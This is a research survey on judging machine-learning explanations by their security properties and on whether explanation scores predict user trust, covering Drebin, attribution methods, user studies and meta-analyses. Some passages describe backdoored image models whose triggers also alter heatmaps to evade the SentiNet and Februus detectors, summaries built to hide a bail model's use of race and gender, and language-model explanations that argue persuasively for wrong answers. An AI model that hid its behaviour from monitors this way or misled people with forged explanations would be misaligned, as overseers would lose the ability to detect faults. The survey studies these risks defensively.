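# Evaluating explanations of machine learning models by their security properties

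## Explanations of model decisions and the security properties they are judged by

An explanation of a machine learning model is information for a person about why the model produced a particular output. A customer might want one for a refused loan, or a doctor for a suspected tumour. Modern neural networks contain so many learned parameters that even their developers cannot follow a decision from start to finish, so researchers have developed many explanation methods, known as explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. Noppel notes in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026) that two European laws, the General Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act, also call for explanations of automated decisions.

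Developers use explanations to find bugs, and security teams would like to use them to catch attacks. But someone who wants to fool the model may also want to fool the person reading the explanation. Researchers therefore also judge explanations by security properties: whether an attacker can forge them, and whether they help a defender assess how weak or compromised the model is.

### A malware detector that lists its reasons

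Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, built a program that checks Android apps for malware on the phone itself. Drebin is a classifier, meaning a function that sorts inputs into classes, here malicious and harmless. It first collects strings from the app's files, such as the permissions the app requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses in its code. The dataset contained roughly 545,000 different strings. Each is a feature, with the value 1 if the app contains it and 0 if it does not. Training on labelled apps gives every feature a weight, positive if it points towards malware and negative if it points away. The app's score is the sum of the weights of the features it contains:

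$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Drebin flags an app if its score exceeds a threshold. In tests on 5,560 malicious and 123,453 harmless apps, it caught 94% of the malware and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless apps.

Explaining a decision takes little computation beyond the sum itself. Drebin picks out the features with the largest weights towards malware and turns them into short sentences for the user. For FakeInstaller, a malware family that hides in repackaged copies of popular apps and sends text messages to premium-rate numbers, the top features averaged over the family were a call to the function sendSMS (weight 1.12), the permission to send text messages (0.84) and the use of telephone hardware (0.57). The user then decides whether those functions fit the app, since sending texts is normal for a messaging app but odd for a wallpaper app. The user's judgement matters for false alarms, because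 most of the harmless apps that Drebin wrongly flagged also sent texts and read sensitive data.

Because Drebin only adds up weights, its list gives exactly the largest terms in the sum. A neural network passes its features through many nonlinear steps, so no single weight belongs to a feature, and anyone who wants a similar list has to construct it.

### Computing an attribution

An attribution is an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Many attribution methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the score rises when one feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Three common versions are:

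$$\text{Gradient}_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

$$\text{Gradient×Input}_i(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

$$\text{IntegratedGradients}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The last formula needs a baseline $x'$, a neutral input such as a black image or an app with no features. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the total change in the feature.

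A toy detector shows how much the three can differ. Let $x_1$ be the number of text-message calls in an app and $x_2$ the number of suspicious network addresses, and let the score be $f(x) = \min(x_1, 1) + 0.5\,x_2$. The first call raises the score by 1 and further calls add nothing. An app with two calls and three addresses scores 2.5, and the baseline (0, 0) scores 0.

| Method | Text-message calls ($x_1 = 2$) | Network addresses ($x_2 = 3$) |
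|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient×Input | 0 | 1.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1.5 |

At two calls the score is flat, so the gradient for $x_1$ is zero, and so is the gradient times the input. But along the path from the baseline, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages one half. Multiplying that average by two gives 1.

The term for $x_1$ is an example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who designed Integrated Gradients partly to fix this failure. They require that if an input and the baseline differ in only one feature and receive different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. Their method also satisfies what they call completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the two outputs, here 1 + 1.5 = 2.5.

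For a linear detector like Drebin, the gradient is the list of weights, which is identical for every app and includes weights for features a given app does not contain. Gradient×Input sets the attributions of those absent features to zero. For a linear detector, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives the same result as Gradient×Input, as Melis, Scalas and colleagues point out in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020).

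Other methods need no gradient. LIME hides parts of the input, queries the model on the altered copies (about 2,000 by default) and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, whose weights are the explanation. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages over all possible orders. Different methods can give very different explanations. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley calculation gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

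A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have received a different output, such as the same app without permission to send texts. Free-text explanations are reasons that a language model writes for its own answer. They read well, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that their faithfulness is questionable, partly because the model generates them by the same process as the answer and has no separate access to how it reached that answer.

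### What an attacker can do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that the model gets it wrong. With images the change may be invisible to the eye. With malware the constraint is different, since the altered app must still do its damage. Removing features risks breaking the app, so Melis and colleagues considered attackers who only add them, for example by requesting a permission the app never uses or inserting code that never runs. The attacker looks for the altered app $x'$ with the lowest score, subject to a limit $\varepsilon$ on the number of added features. Model robustness is how much the attacker must change before the output changes. (A defender could blunt this particular attack by discarding every feature that comes from code the app never executes, which would push the attacker towards riskier edits.)

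In a linear detector, each added feature changes the score by exactly its weight. An attacker who knows the weights would therefore add the features with the most negative weights among those the app lacks. Drebin's explanation lists only features the app contains, so it can correctly account for why Drebin flagged the app and still omit every feature the attacker would add. Melis and colleagues asked whether the distribution of importance across such a list could still indicate how hard a model is to evade. They reasoned that a model that spreads importance evenly over many features should be harder to evade.

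A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model. The attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some of the training data and ties it to a chosen output, so that the trained model gives that output whenever the trigger appears. Models also learn shortcuts without an attacker. Noppel recounts how Lapuschkin and colleagues found an image classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. A watermark appears as often as the data happen to contain it, but the attacker chooses when a trigger appears, so it may never appear during testing.

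Claims about security need a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, wants and can change. A malware author might know Drebin's weights and be able to add twenty features to an app, but have no access to the phone's copy of the model. A contractor who trained the model could alter the model itself. Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK*, distinguish attackers who can alter the input, the model, or the whole system that produces both prediction and explanation. A company that controls the whole system could run a biased model and report explanations from an unbiased one. Attackers may also have different aims, since one may want a false prediction with an innocent-looking explanation, while another may want a false explanation for a prediction that stays correct.

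### Two questions under one word

The term "robust" has caused a lot of confusion in research on explanations. Chen, Subhash and colleagues, in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, complain that researchers use one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity, and Noppel and Wressnegger found the same problem with "robustness" in particular. The word can refer to at least two properties. Explanation robustness is how little an explanation changes when someone manipulates the input or the model within stated limits. Diagnostic value is whether the explanation lets a reader infer something true about the model's security, such as how easily an attacker could evade it.

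An explanation can have the first property and lack the second. Suppose Drebin attached the sentence "App requests permission to send SMS" to every verdict on every app. The explanation would stay the same however an app was changed, so readers would learn nothing from it. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) show formally in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that if the goal is an explanation that changes as little as possible when the input changes a little, the optimum is a constant, which they call vacuous. Noppel and Wressnegger, working on security, likewise dismiss the strictest notion in their hierarchy, which requires all explanations to be equivalent, as "not useful in practice".

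The plain gradient of a linear detector is a less artificial case, and it shows that diagnostic value depends on what the reader is trying to infer. This gradient is also the same for every app, so it cannot help anyone tell which apps are easy to disguise and which are hard. But it differs between detectors, so someone comparing two detectors could learn from their weights.

Backdoors are the opposite case, in which an explanation is informative but an attacker can break it. On an ordinary backdoored image classifier, an attribution tends to mark the trigger as the most important region, and defenders have built detection tools that rely on this. Noppel and co-workers then trained models in which the trigger changes the explanation as well as the prediction, and these models evaded two of those tools, SentiNet and Februus. An attacker who plans for explanations can therefore use the heatmap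 to hide the backdoor.

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) also distinguishes the two directions. Training a model on adversarial examples changes the features it learns. For images, these features are often easier for people to interpret, though this need not hold for other data. A small change to an input can also greatly change the explanation without changing the prediction. Evidence on one point does not settle the other, so a vendor who shows that a detector's explanations barely change under noise has not shown that the detector is hard to evade.

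### What makes an explanation good

People who disagree about an explanation are often applying different standards. One standard is that an explanation is good if it helps somebody decide. Chen and colleagues note that a hospital vetting a cardiac warning system and a loan applicant wondering what to change need different things, so quality depends on the task. The benefit may be calibrated trust, which is high when the model is right and low when it is wrong. Noppel describes an experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues in which 410 people picked mushrooms in a virtual forest and decided with an AI app's help whether to eat them. Those who also saw explanations had better calibrated trust. The worry about this standard is that false explanations can also be persuasive.

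Others ask for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. Human expectations are a poor guide to that. When Sundararajan and colleagues explained a classifier's verdict on a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, pixels on the leaf also received credit. A reader might call that a mistake, but the model may well have used the leaf. Yeh and colleagues offer a computed test instead. Take a perturbation $I$ from the input, use the attribution $\Phi$ to predict how far the output will fall, and average the squared error over many perturbations:

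$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

The result depends on the choice of perturbations. In the toy detector above, the gradient predicts the effect of very small perturbations perfectly, but if both features drop to zero, it predicts a fall of 1.5 when the true fall is 2.5, a squared error of 1. A claim that an explanation is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the perturbations.

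Free-text explanations raise a similar difficulty. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that other models predicted a language model's behaviour more accurately, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, when given its explanations of itself. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025) instead identify the concepts an explanation mentions and check inside the model whether those concepts influence the answer. An explanation could plausibly help predict a model's behaviour while mentioning concepts that did not influence its answer.

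For security, an explanation must also remain informative during an attack. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) calls a method robust if no adversarial perturbation can decouple the explanation from the prediction, which is a better target than requiring only that the explanation stay unchanged. Noppel argues that forgeable explanations may leave a system more vulnerable than having none, because operators accept a plausible explanation without scrutiny. This standard may be stricter than a developer needs when debugging a model on trusted data.

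Faithfulness and resistance to attack do not always conflict. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate averaging of an explanation over nearby inputs made it both more stable and more faithful. The two can conflict when a small change to the input flips the model's output, because a faithful explanation should then change too. Chen and colleagues warn that explanations that do not change under such attacks can mislead people.

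## Do computed quality scores predict what users trust?

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers who propose an explanation method mostly defend it with performance metrics, which are scores computed without human judgement, such as the infidelity formula of Yeh and colleagues. This practice assumes that explanations with better scores will help people understand the model, or trust it when they should. Researchers who have tested this assumption have mostly found a weak link or none, though a few scores do predict how well people perform.

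### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Accuracy is the share of a model's predictions that are right on a set of test cases, and it is the same whoever uses the model. Users' trust also depends on who they are, what they have to decide and how the output looks to them.

In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) asked 196 people to imagine running a company that had to choose a classifier for handwritten digits. In one part of the study, 100 of them compared two models with identical accuracy figures. For each model, they also saw a map of the data made with a method called Unsupervised DeepView, which marks an image as uncertain if the model is unsure about it or if the image could easily be an attack. Participants trusted the model with far fewer uncertain images more, giving it an average rating of 2.91, against 3.51 for the other,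 on a six-point scale where 1 is best.

It is less clear that they had good reasons. Of the 85 who explained their choice, 36 based it on the number of uncertain points and 29 on whether the labels fitted the example images. Both cues favoured the same model, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, but a model that gives wrong predictions with high confidence could also produce a map with few uncertain points. Overall, people who saw the map were no more satisfied with the explanation, and trusted it no more, than people who saw only accuracy figures.

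Trust can also come from facts that have nothing to do with the model's output. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) describes a project in Vienna where residents helped build a tool that showed their carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculation made little difference to them. They trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers, not a company, had built it.

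The task matters because some errors do more harm than others. If one app in a thousand is malicious, a detector that passes every app is 99.9% accurate but useless to a security team. A model with a backdoor can also score well on ordinary test data, because that data doesn't include the inputs an attacker would use.

### Reported trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Researchers use "trust" to mean at least three things. Reported trust is what people say in a questionnaire, such as agreeing with "I trust the results". Reliance is how often they accept the model's answers. Calibrated trust is higher when those answers are right and lower when they are wrong.

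Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. Anna accepts all 100 answers. Ben accepts 76 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones. Carla accepts 80 answers at random, on average 64 right and 16 wrong. A decision is appropriate if the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

| User | Answers accepted | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Appropriate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
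| Anna | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Ben | 80 | 76 | 4 | 92 |
| Carla | 80 | 64 | 16 | 68 |

Ben relies on the model less than Anna does and decides better. Carla relies on it as much as Ben does, and her acceptance rate matches the model's accuracy, but she would do better if she accepted everything. A researcher who recorded only reliance could not tell Ben from Carla, and all three might give the same answer on a questionnaire. Newen and colleagues define calibration as a balance between people's trust and the system's actual trustworthiness. That definition works for comparing whole models, but Carla would pass a test based on it if the test looked only at her overall acceptance rate.

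The value of rejecting a wrong answer depends on the task. If there are only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one gives Ben the right one, so he ends up with 92 correct decisions. If there are seven, he still has to find the right one. In security, the four wrong answers that Ben accepted may also matter more than four errors normally would, because an attacker will look for errors of that kind.

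A chess experiment shows that questionnaire answers and performance can diverge. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), online workers solved practice puzzles with a computer's recommended moves and then solved test puzzles alone. One group got useful explanations of the moves, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Another got empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got none. The three groups were about equally satisfied, and the two that received explanations did not differ significantly in how they rated the explanatory power of what they read. But on the test puzzles, which were scored on a scale that rewarded speed and few moves, the group with useful explanations averaged 0.129, compared with 0.102 for the group with empty ones (p = 0.024).

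The result has weaknesses. The group without explanations scored 0.110, which was not significantly worse than the group with useful ones, and the researchers discarded 163 of 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes. But the result fits a wider pattern. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of heatmaps for image classifiers, reports that the ranking of two explanation methods can reverse when researchers measure people's performance instead of their opinions. A claim that a metric predicts "trust" therefore needs to specify which measurement of trust it means.

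### Seven metrics against the ratings of 167 people

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), the most direct test of such metrics, used people's opinions. The researchers trained classifiers on three public datasets to predict whether a mushroom is edible or poisonous, which of seven weight categories a person belongs to, and whether a patient has heart disease. For each test case, a program searched for a counterfactual, such as the same mushroom with another odour. From the successful results, the researchers sampled 85 counterfactuals (30 each for mushrooms and obesity, and 25 for heart disease), preserving the spread of metric values.

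They then computed seven common metrics for each one:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | How many features changed |
| Proximity | The total size of the changes |
| Closeness | Average distance from the counterfactual to its five nearest training examples |
| Diversity | How independent the changed features are of one another |
| Oracle score | How strongly the model and a separately trained classifier both assign the new class |
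| Trust score | Distance to the nearest other class, divided by distance to the predicted class |
| Completeness | How much of the importance of the top five features, according to SHAP, belongs to features that changed |

The "trust score", despite its name, involves no people. It is a ratio of distances in the data.

The 167 participants each saw 12 counterfactuals, laid out as tables with the changed features highlighted. For each one, they judged whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Every counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. The five ratings were strongly correlated, so the researchers also averaged them into one quality score.

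Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with combined quality (r = 0.307, p = 0.004). It accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings (r²). The other six correlations were weaker than 0.1.

The results differed by dataset. For mushrooms, sparsity, diversity, proximity and closeness correlated negatively with several ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, diversity, trust score and completeness correlated positively with ratings (0.37 to 0.52), and for heart disease no correlation was significant. Because diversity correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms but positively for obesity, it can't be used as a general measure of quality. Some of these results may also be due to chance. Seven metrics, six ratings and three datasets give 126 correlations, and about six would pass the usual significance threshold even if no metric were related to any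 rating.

The direction of the correlations is also unclear. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes to the mushrooms. But their rating scale ran from 1 for "Definitely Yes" to 4 for "Definitely No", so a negative correlation between the number of changes and the rating means that people preferred more changes. The conclusion holds if the researchers reversed the scale before the analysis, but they don't report doing so. Reversing the scale would not change the strength of the correlations.

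Combining metrics did not reliably predict users' ratings either. The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations of the seven metrics with five kinds of statistical model, and tested each on counterfactuals left out of the fitting. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating, and negative for worse ones. Linear models averaged −1.25, and random forests, the best kind, averaged −0.47. In one of the better cases, satisfaction with the heart disease counterfactuals, a random forest with three metrics reached 0.33, and adding more metrics lowered the score. Even 0.33 probably overstates how well the metrics predict satisfaction, since it is the best of 127 attempts on only 25 counterfactuals.

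The small number of data points also limits what the negative findings show. Each dataset's sample gave an 80% chance of detecting a large correlation, of 0.5 or more, so a real correlation of 0.3 within one dataset could easily have been missed. For seven metrics combined, the study had the same chance of detecting an R² of 0.40 or more, and detecting 0.15 would have taken about 89 counterfactuals per dataset. Individual raters also agreed little, and noisy ratings make any correlation look weaker than it is. Liedeker and colleagues reasonably argue that a metric good enough to replace human judges would have shown a large effect. Their study is evidence against using these metrics as substitutes for people, but it does not show that the metrics carry no information.

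The study also measured perceived quality rather than trust. Participants never had to accept or reject a prediction, so the results don't show whether a high-scoring counterfactual would have helped anyone catch a poisonous mushroom that the model had misclassified as edible.

### An experiment that varied fidelity and robustness

In *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues at the University of Technology Sydney asked thirty people, recruited through the researchers' social networks, to predict secondary school students' grades with the help of attributions from LIME and SHAP. The researchers altered the attributions by hand so that high-fidelity versions agreed with a ranking of the features by their importance to the model and low-fidelity versions departed far from it. In a third condition, participants got no explanation.

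"Fidelity" here means something close to faithfulness, and the yardstick is imperfect, because it ranks features over the whole dataset while an attribution concerns one student. A feature that matters little on average may decide a particular case. (Fidelity in the stricter sense, agreement between a simple model's outputs and those of the model it explains, is no guarantee either, since a perfect match can still mislead people about the model's reasons.)

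To vary explanation robustness, the researchers showed a student's record, made two small changes to it, one after the other, and updated the explanation each time. The feature weights changed slightly in the high-robustness version and a lot in the low-robustness version.

After each task, participants rated their trust on a five-point scale. The researchers also computed what they call behaviour-based trust, the share of appropriate decisions. The two measures gave these results:

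| Comparison | Reported trust | Share of appropriate decisions |
|---|---|---|
| High fidelity against no explanation | No significant difference | Higher with the explanation |
| Low fidelity against no explanation | No significant difference | Higher with the explanation |
| High against low fidelity | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| High against low robustness | No significant difference | Higher with high robustness |

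For robustness, people reported the same trust in both versions but made better decisions when the explanations stayed stable (t = 3.84, p < 0.001). Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that robustness raises trust. That reading is doubtful, because the share of appropriate decisions measures how well people did rather than how much they trusted the system. In the example above, Ben scores 92 on this measure and Anna 80, although Anna accepts every answer. A simpler account is that people predicted worse because wildly swinging weights are hard to use, and they either didn't notice or didn't blame the system.

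The fidelity result is more worrying because it suggests that users may not spot a bad explanation. People did about as well with deliberately wrong attributions as with accurate ones, and reported the same trust in both. But the experiment was small. Each of the 30 participants saw each condition only twice, and finding no significant difference does not show that there is none. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Papenmeier and colleagues in which low-fidelity explanations did reduce trust. The researchers' changes to the student records were also harmless, whereas an attacker would choose the most damaging ones.

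### Pooled results on trust and on performance

Meta-analyses help when individual studies are this small, because they combine the results of many. Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.17 to 0.22. They call the correlation "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak on the scale they cite, which defines weak as 0.1 to 0.3. A correlation of 0.20 would mean that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

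The narrow interval describes the average, but the studies differed far more than chance would explain (I², the share of variation due to real differences between studies, was 78%). The spread that Atf and Lewis report suggests a true correlation between roughly zero and 0.37 in a typical setting. The studies covered subjects from data governance to interface design, and most measured trust with questionnaires. Someone who likes a system may rate it as both clear and trustworthy, which would produce a correlation even if the explanations had no effect. Above all, the figure concerns how much people trust a system, not whether they should. Atf and Lewis themselves distinguish trust, a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the system.

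Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, comes closer to measuring calibrated trust by pooling studies of how often people made the correct decision. The analysis covers 33 studies from 27 articles, all with classification tasks. It reports effects as standardised mean differences, where the difference between two groups' averages is divided by the standard deviation.

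| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

Most of the benefit evidently comes from the advice. If individual accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would improve accuracy by little more than one percentage point. Studies at high risk of bias reported larger gains, averaging 0.28, while those at low risk averaged 0.05, which is not distinguishable from zero. Attributions had a small positive effect of 0.11 and counterfactuals had none, but the differences between types of explanation were not significant.

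If explanations regularly helped people tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, their users would resemble Ben and would do better than people who received the same advice without explanations. On average, they do barely better. This is fairly strong evidence that adding an explanation is not enough to calibrate trust. It is weaker evidence about metrics, because too few of the studies reported the validity of their explanations for Haag to examine whether better ones helped more. Haag also left out decision time, long-term learning and studies in which people had to predict the model's output. Those prediction studies have produced the best evidence for computed scores.

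### Where scores do predict human performance

Early results were discouraging. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) tested how useful attribution methods were to people in three realistic scenarios and compared the results with the methods' scores on Deletion, a faithfulness metric that measures how far the model's output falls when the features marked as important are removed. The scores predicted usefulness poorly, and the relationship may even have been slightly negative. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) reached a similar conclusion from experiments on human perception. Faithfulness metrics also disagree with one another.

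A null result can also come from an experiment that is too insensitive to detect an effect. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) points out that participants can answer true-or-false questions correctly by guessing and may give favourable ratings out of politeness. With photographs, people can often recognise the object themselves and ignore a poor heatmap.

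Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, designed an experiment to avoid both problems. They generated jagged curves, each with a hidden peak (class A) or valley (class B). The curves had many other peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed a heatmap to know where to look. The heatmap either covered the hidden feature fully or was shifted so that they overlapped by 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, the 200 participants predicted the class of 20 more curves without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

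| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy of participants | Share who agreed they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | not reported |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Correctness mattered here, and the result is causal because the researchers set it themselves. But the relation was not linear. Lowering correctness from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, as people were already close to guessing, and the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Two explanation methods whose scores differ by a few points might therefore be equally useful. Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, and 11 of those 23 could not name the pattern correctly afterwards.

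When Baer and colleagues showed people heatmaps that were 70% correct, nobody scored above 75%, yet two in five still believed they understood the system. People's ratings of the explanations tracked their performance only when the heatmaps were fully correct. An attacker who could shift a heatmap slightly might therefore make it useless to many readers without their noticing. However, the study tested no attacks, and it used artificial data and a simulated classifier that was always right.

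A more practical approach is to build the score around the user's task. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called SimEvals. The researcher first chooses the question participants will have to answer, such as what a model will predict for a given person. The researcher then trains a second model, the agent, on the information participants would see, such as the person's data and a SHAP explanation, together with the correct answers. The agent's accuracy on new cases shows how much that information helps to answer the question. By repeating this for each explanation method, the researcher can rank the methods before recruiting participants.

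They tested SimEvals on three tasks: predicting a model's output, judging whether the output would rise if one feature increased, and detecting faults in a model's training data. Where the agent did significantly better with one explanation than with another, people did too. This is a success for a computed score, probably because the score measures usefulness for a particular question, whereas Deletion measures a general property of the explanation. But the agent lacks human biases, so its accuracy does not predict people's accuracy, and small differences between explanations may not carry over to people. SimEvals is best at weeding out explanations that lack the necessary information, but it cannot show whether people will trust the remaining ones too much.

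Automatic scores have also matched human judgement about the inside of a network. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces a score for how easily people can understand single units of image models, and the score correlates well with earlier human measurements. The project's companion page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, adds that the score ranks whole models in the same order as human tests did, and the workshop version of the paper describes a further experiment with people that confirmed the score's predictions. But a unit that is easy to understand may still belong to a model with a backdoor, so the score predicts how well people can understand a model, not whether they should trust it.

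## Experiments in which misleading explanations win trust

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) tested explanations designed to make a bad model look good. Some explanations in the studies above were poor, but none were designed for this purpose. Lakkaraju and Bastani wrote accurate summaries of a model that used race and gender, but omitted both features from them. They found that most law students who read the summaries would use the model. Later researchers have tested how far the reasons a language model gives can lead people to trust a wrong answer.

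### A perfect match that names the wrong feature

Lakkaraju and Bastani assume that a reader sorts features into desired ones that the model should use, prohibited ones that it should not, and others that don't matter. They assume the reader trusts the model if the explanation mentions the desired features, omits the prohibited ones and has high enough fidelity (agreement with the model's outputs). They call an explanation misleading if it leads people to trust an untrustworthy model or reject a trustworthy one.

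Their proof that high fidelity offers no protection needs only two features. Let $x_1$ be desired and $x_2$ prohibited, and suppose the two are equal in every case in the data. The model $B$ and the explanation $E$ are:

$$B(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_2\ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad E(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_1\ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Because $x_1 = x_2$, the two conditions hold in the same cases, so $E$ matches every prediction and has 100% fidelity. But $E$ refers only to $x_1$, which the model never uses.

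Both rules treat everyone in the data identically, but the explanation can still mislead the reader about new cases in which the two features don't move together. If a new case has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, the explanation predicts 1 and the model outputs 0. Likewise, a summary that omits a backdoor's trigger can match every prediction on test data that doesn't contain the trigger.

Real features rarely match perfectly, so Lakkaraju and Bastani prove a second result for approximate matches. Suppose the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model in 1% of cases, the best model that a reader would find acceptable disagrees with the original in 2%, and explaining that second model in acceptable terms adds 1% error. Then some acceptable-looking explanation disagrees with the original in at most 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 = 6% of cases, so it could mislead anyone satisfied with 94% fidelity.

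### Law students and a biased bail model

To test this on people, the researchers used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US courts had released on bail. They asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which of 37 features a model should and should not use. Race and gender topped the prohibited list, and previous jail terms and missed court dates topped the desired list. The researchers then built a classifier from if-then rules that used race and gender but not previous jail terms or missed court dates, and it was right in 83% of test cases.

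In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the classifier's actual rules or one of three summaries. They were asked whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the group saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual rules | Included | Omitted | 100% | 9.1% |
| First summary | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
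| Second summary | Omitted | Omitted | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third summary | Omitted | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani report that people were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model when shown the third summary, which was misleading, as when shown the actual rules. The figure is not a comparison with people who saw no explanation, or with the same people before they read one.

The percentages suggest groups of about ten people. The 9.1% is probably 1 person in 11 and the 88% probably 8 in 9, which gives the ratio of 9.8. If one more person had trusted the actual rules, the ratio would have been 4.9. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, since a difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.001). Comparing the first and third summaries better isolates the effect of including race and gender, because both summaries included the desired features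 and had similar fidelity. Trust was 10% with race and gender in the summary and 88% without them.

The students applied a sensible rule to a summary that hid the relevant facts. But even an honest explanation can leave a bias hard to see. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) asked participants to predict whether people would repay loans on time, with help from a model deliberately biased against women. One version of the model used gender directly. Another used the applicant's university, which could reveal gender because some were women's colleges. Attributions helped people notice the unfairness in the first version but not in the second. They also made people more likely to go along with the biased predictions in both versions, even the one where they helped people notice the unfairness.

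### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

An ordinary adversarial example may fail if someone is checking the output. A driver who sees that the car has misread a traffic sign can take over. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, ask when an attacker can still succeed despite such checks. If an expert is mistaken and the model is right, the attacker can change the model's output to confirm the expert's error. A convincing explanation may also persuade an expert that a wrong classification is correct.

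Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied this second opportunity with text from a language model. Their attacker cannot change the question, the model or the displayed answer, and controls only how the explanation argues for an answer that is wrong. They measure the attacker's success with the trust miscalibration gap:

$$\Delta T(q,s)=\mathbb{E}_u\big[T(u,q,e_A(q,s))\big]-\mathbb{E}_u\big[T(u,q,e_B(q))\big]$$

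Here $T$ is the trust, from 1 to 7, that user $u$ reports on question $q$. The adversarial explanation $e_A$ defends a wrong answer in style $s$, and the benign explanation $e_B$ supports the right one. The gap is large and negative when users can tell the right answer from the wrong one, near zero when they trust both about equally, and positive when they trust the wrong answer more.

The 205 participants came from a US university and an online job platform. Each saw 40 multiple-choice exam questions in random order, 10 with right answers and valid explanations and 30 with wrong answers and persuasive explanations. One explanation supported the wrong answer that the epiglottis moves upward during swallowing by comparing the epiglottis to a lid and citing a real physiology textbook. After each question, participants rated their trust and gave the main reason for their rating.

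| Main reason for the rating | Share of ratings (wrong / right answers) | Mean trust, wrong answers | Mean trust, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% / 64.5% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Own knowledge | 19.9% / 24.6% | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Attitude to AI | 14.4% / 10.6% | 4.03 | 3.98 |

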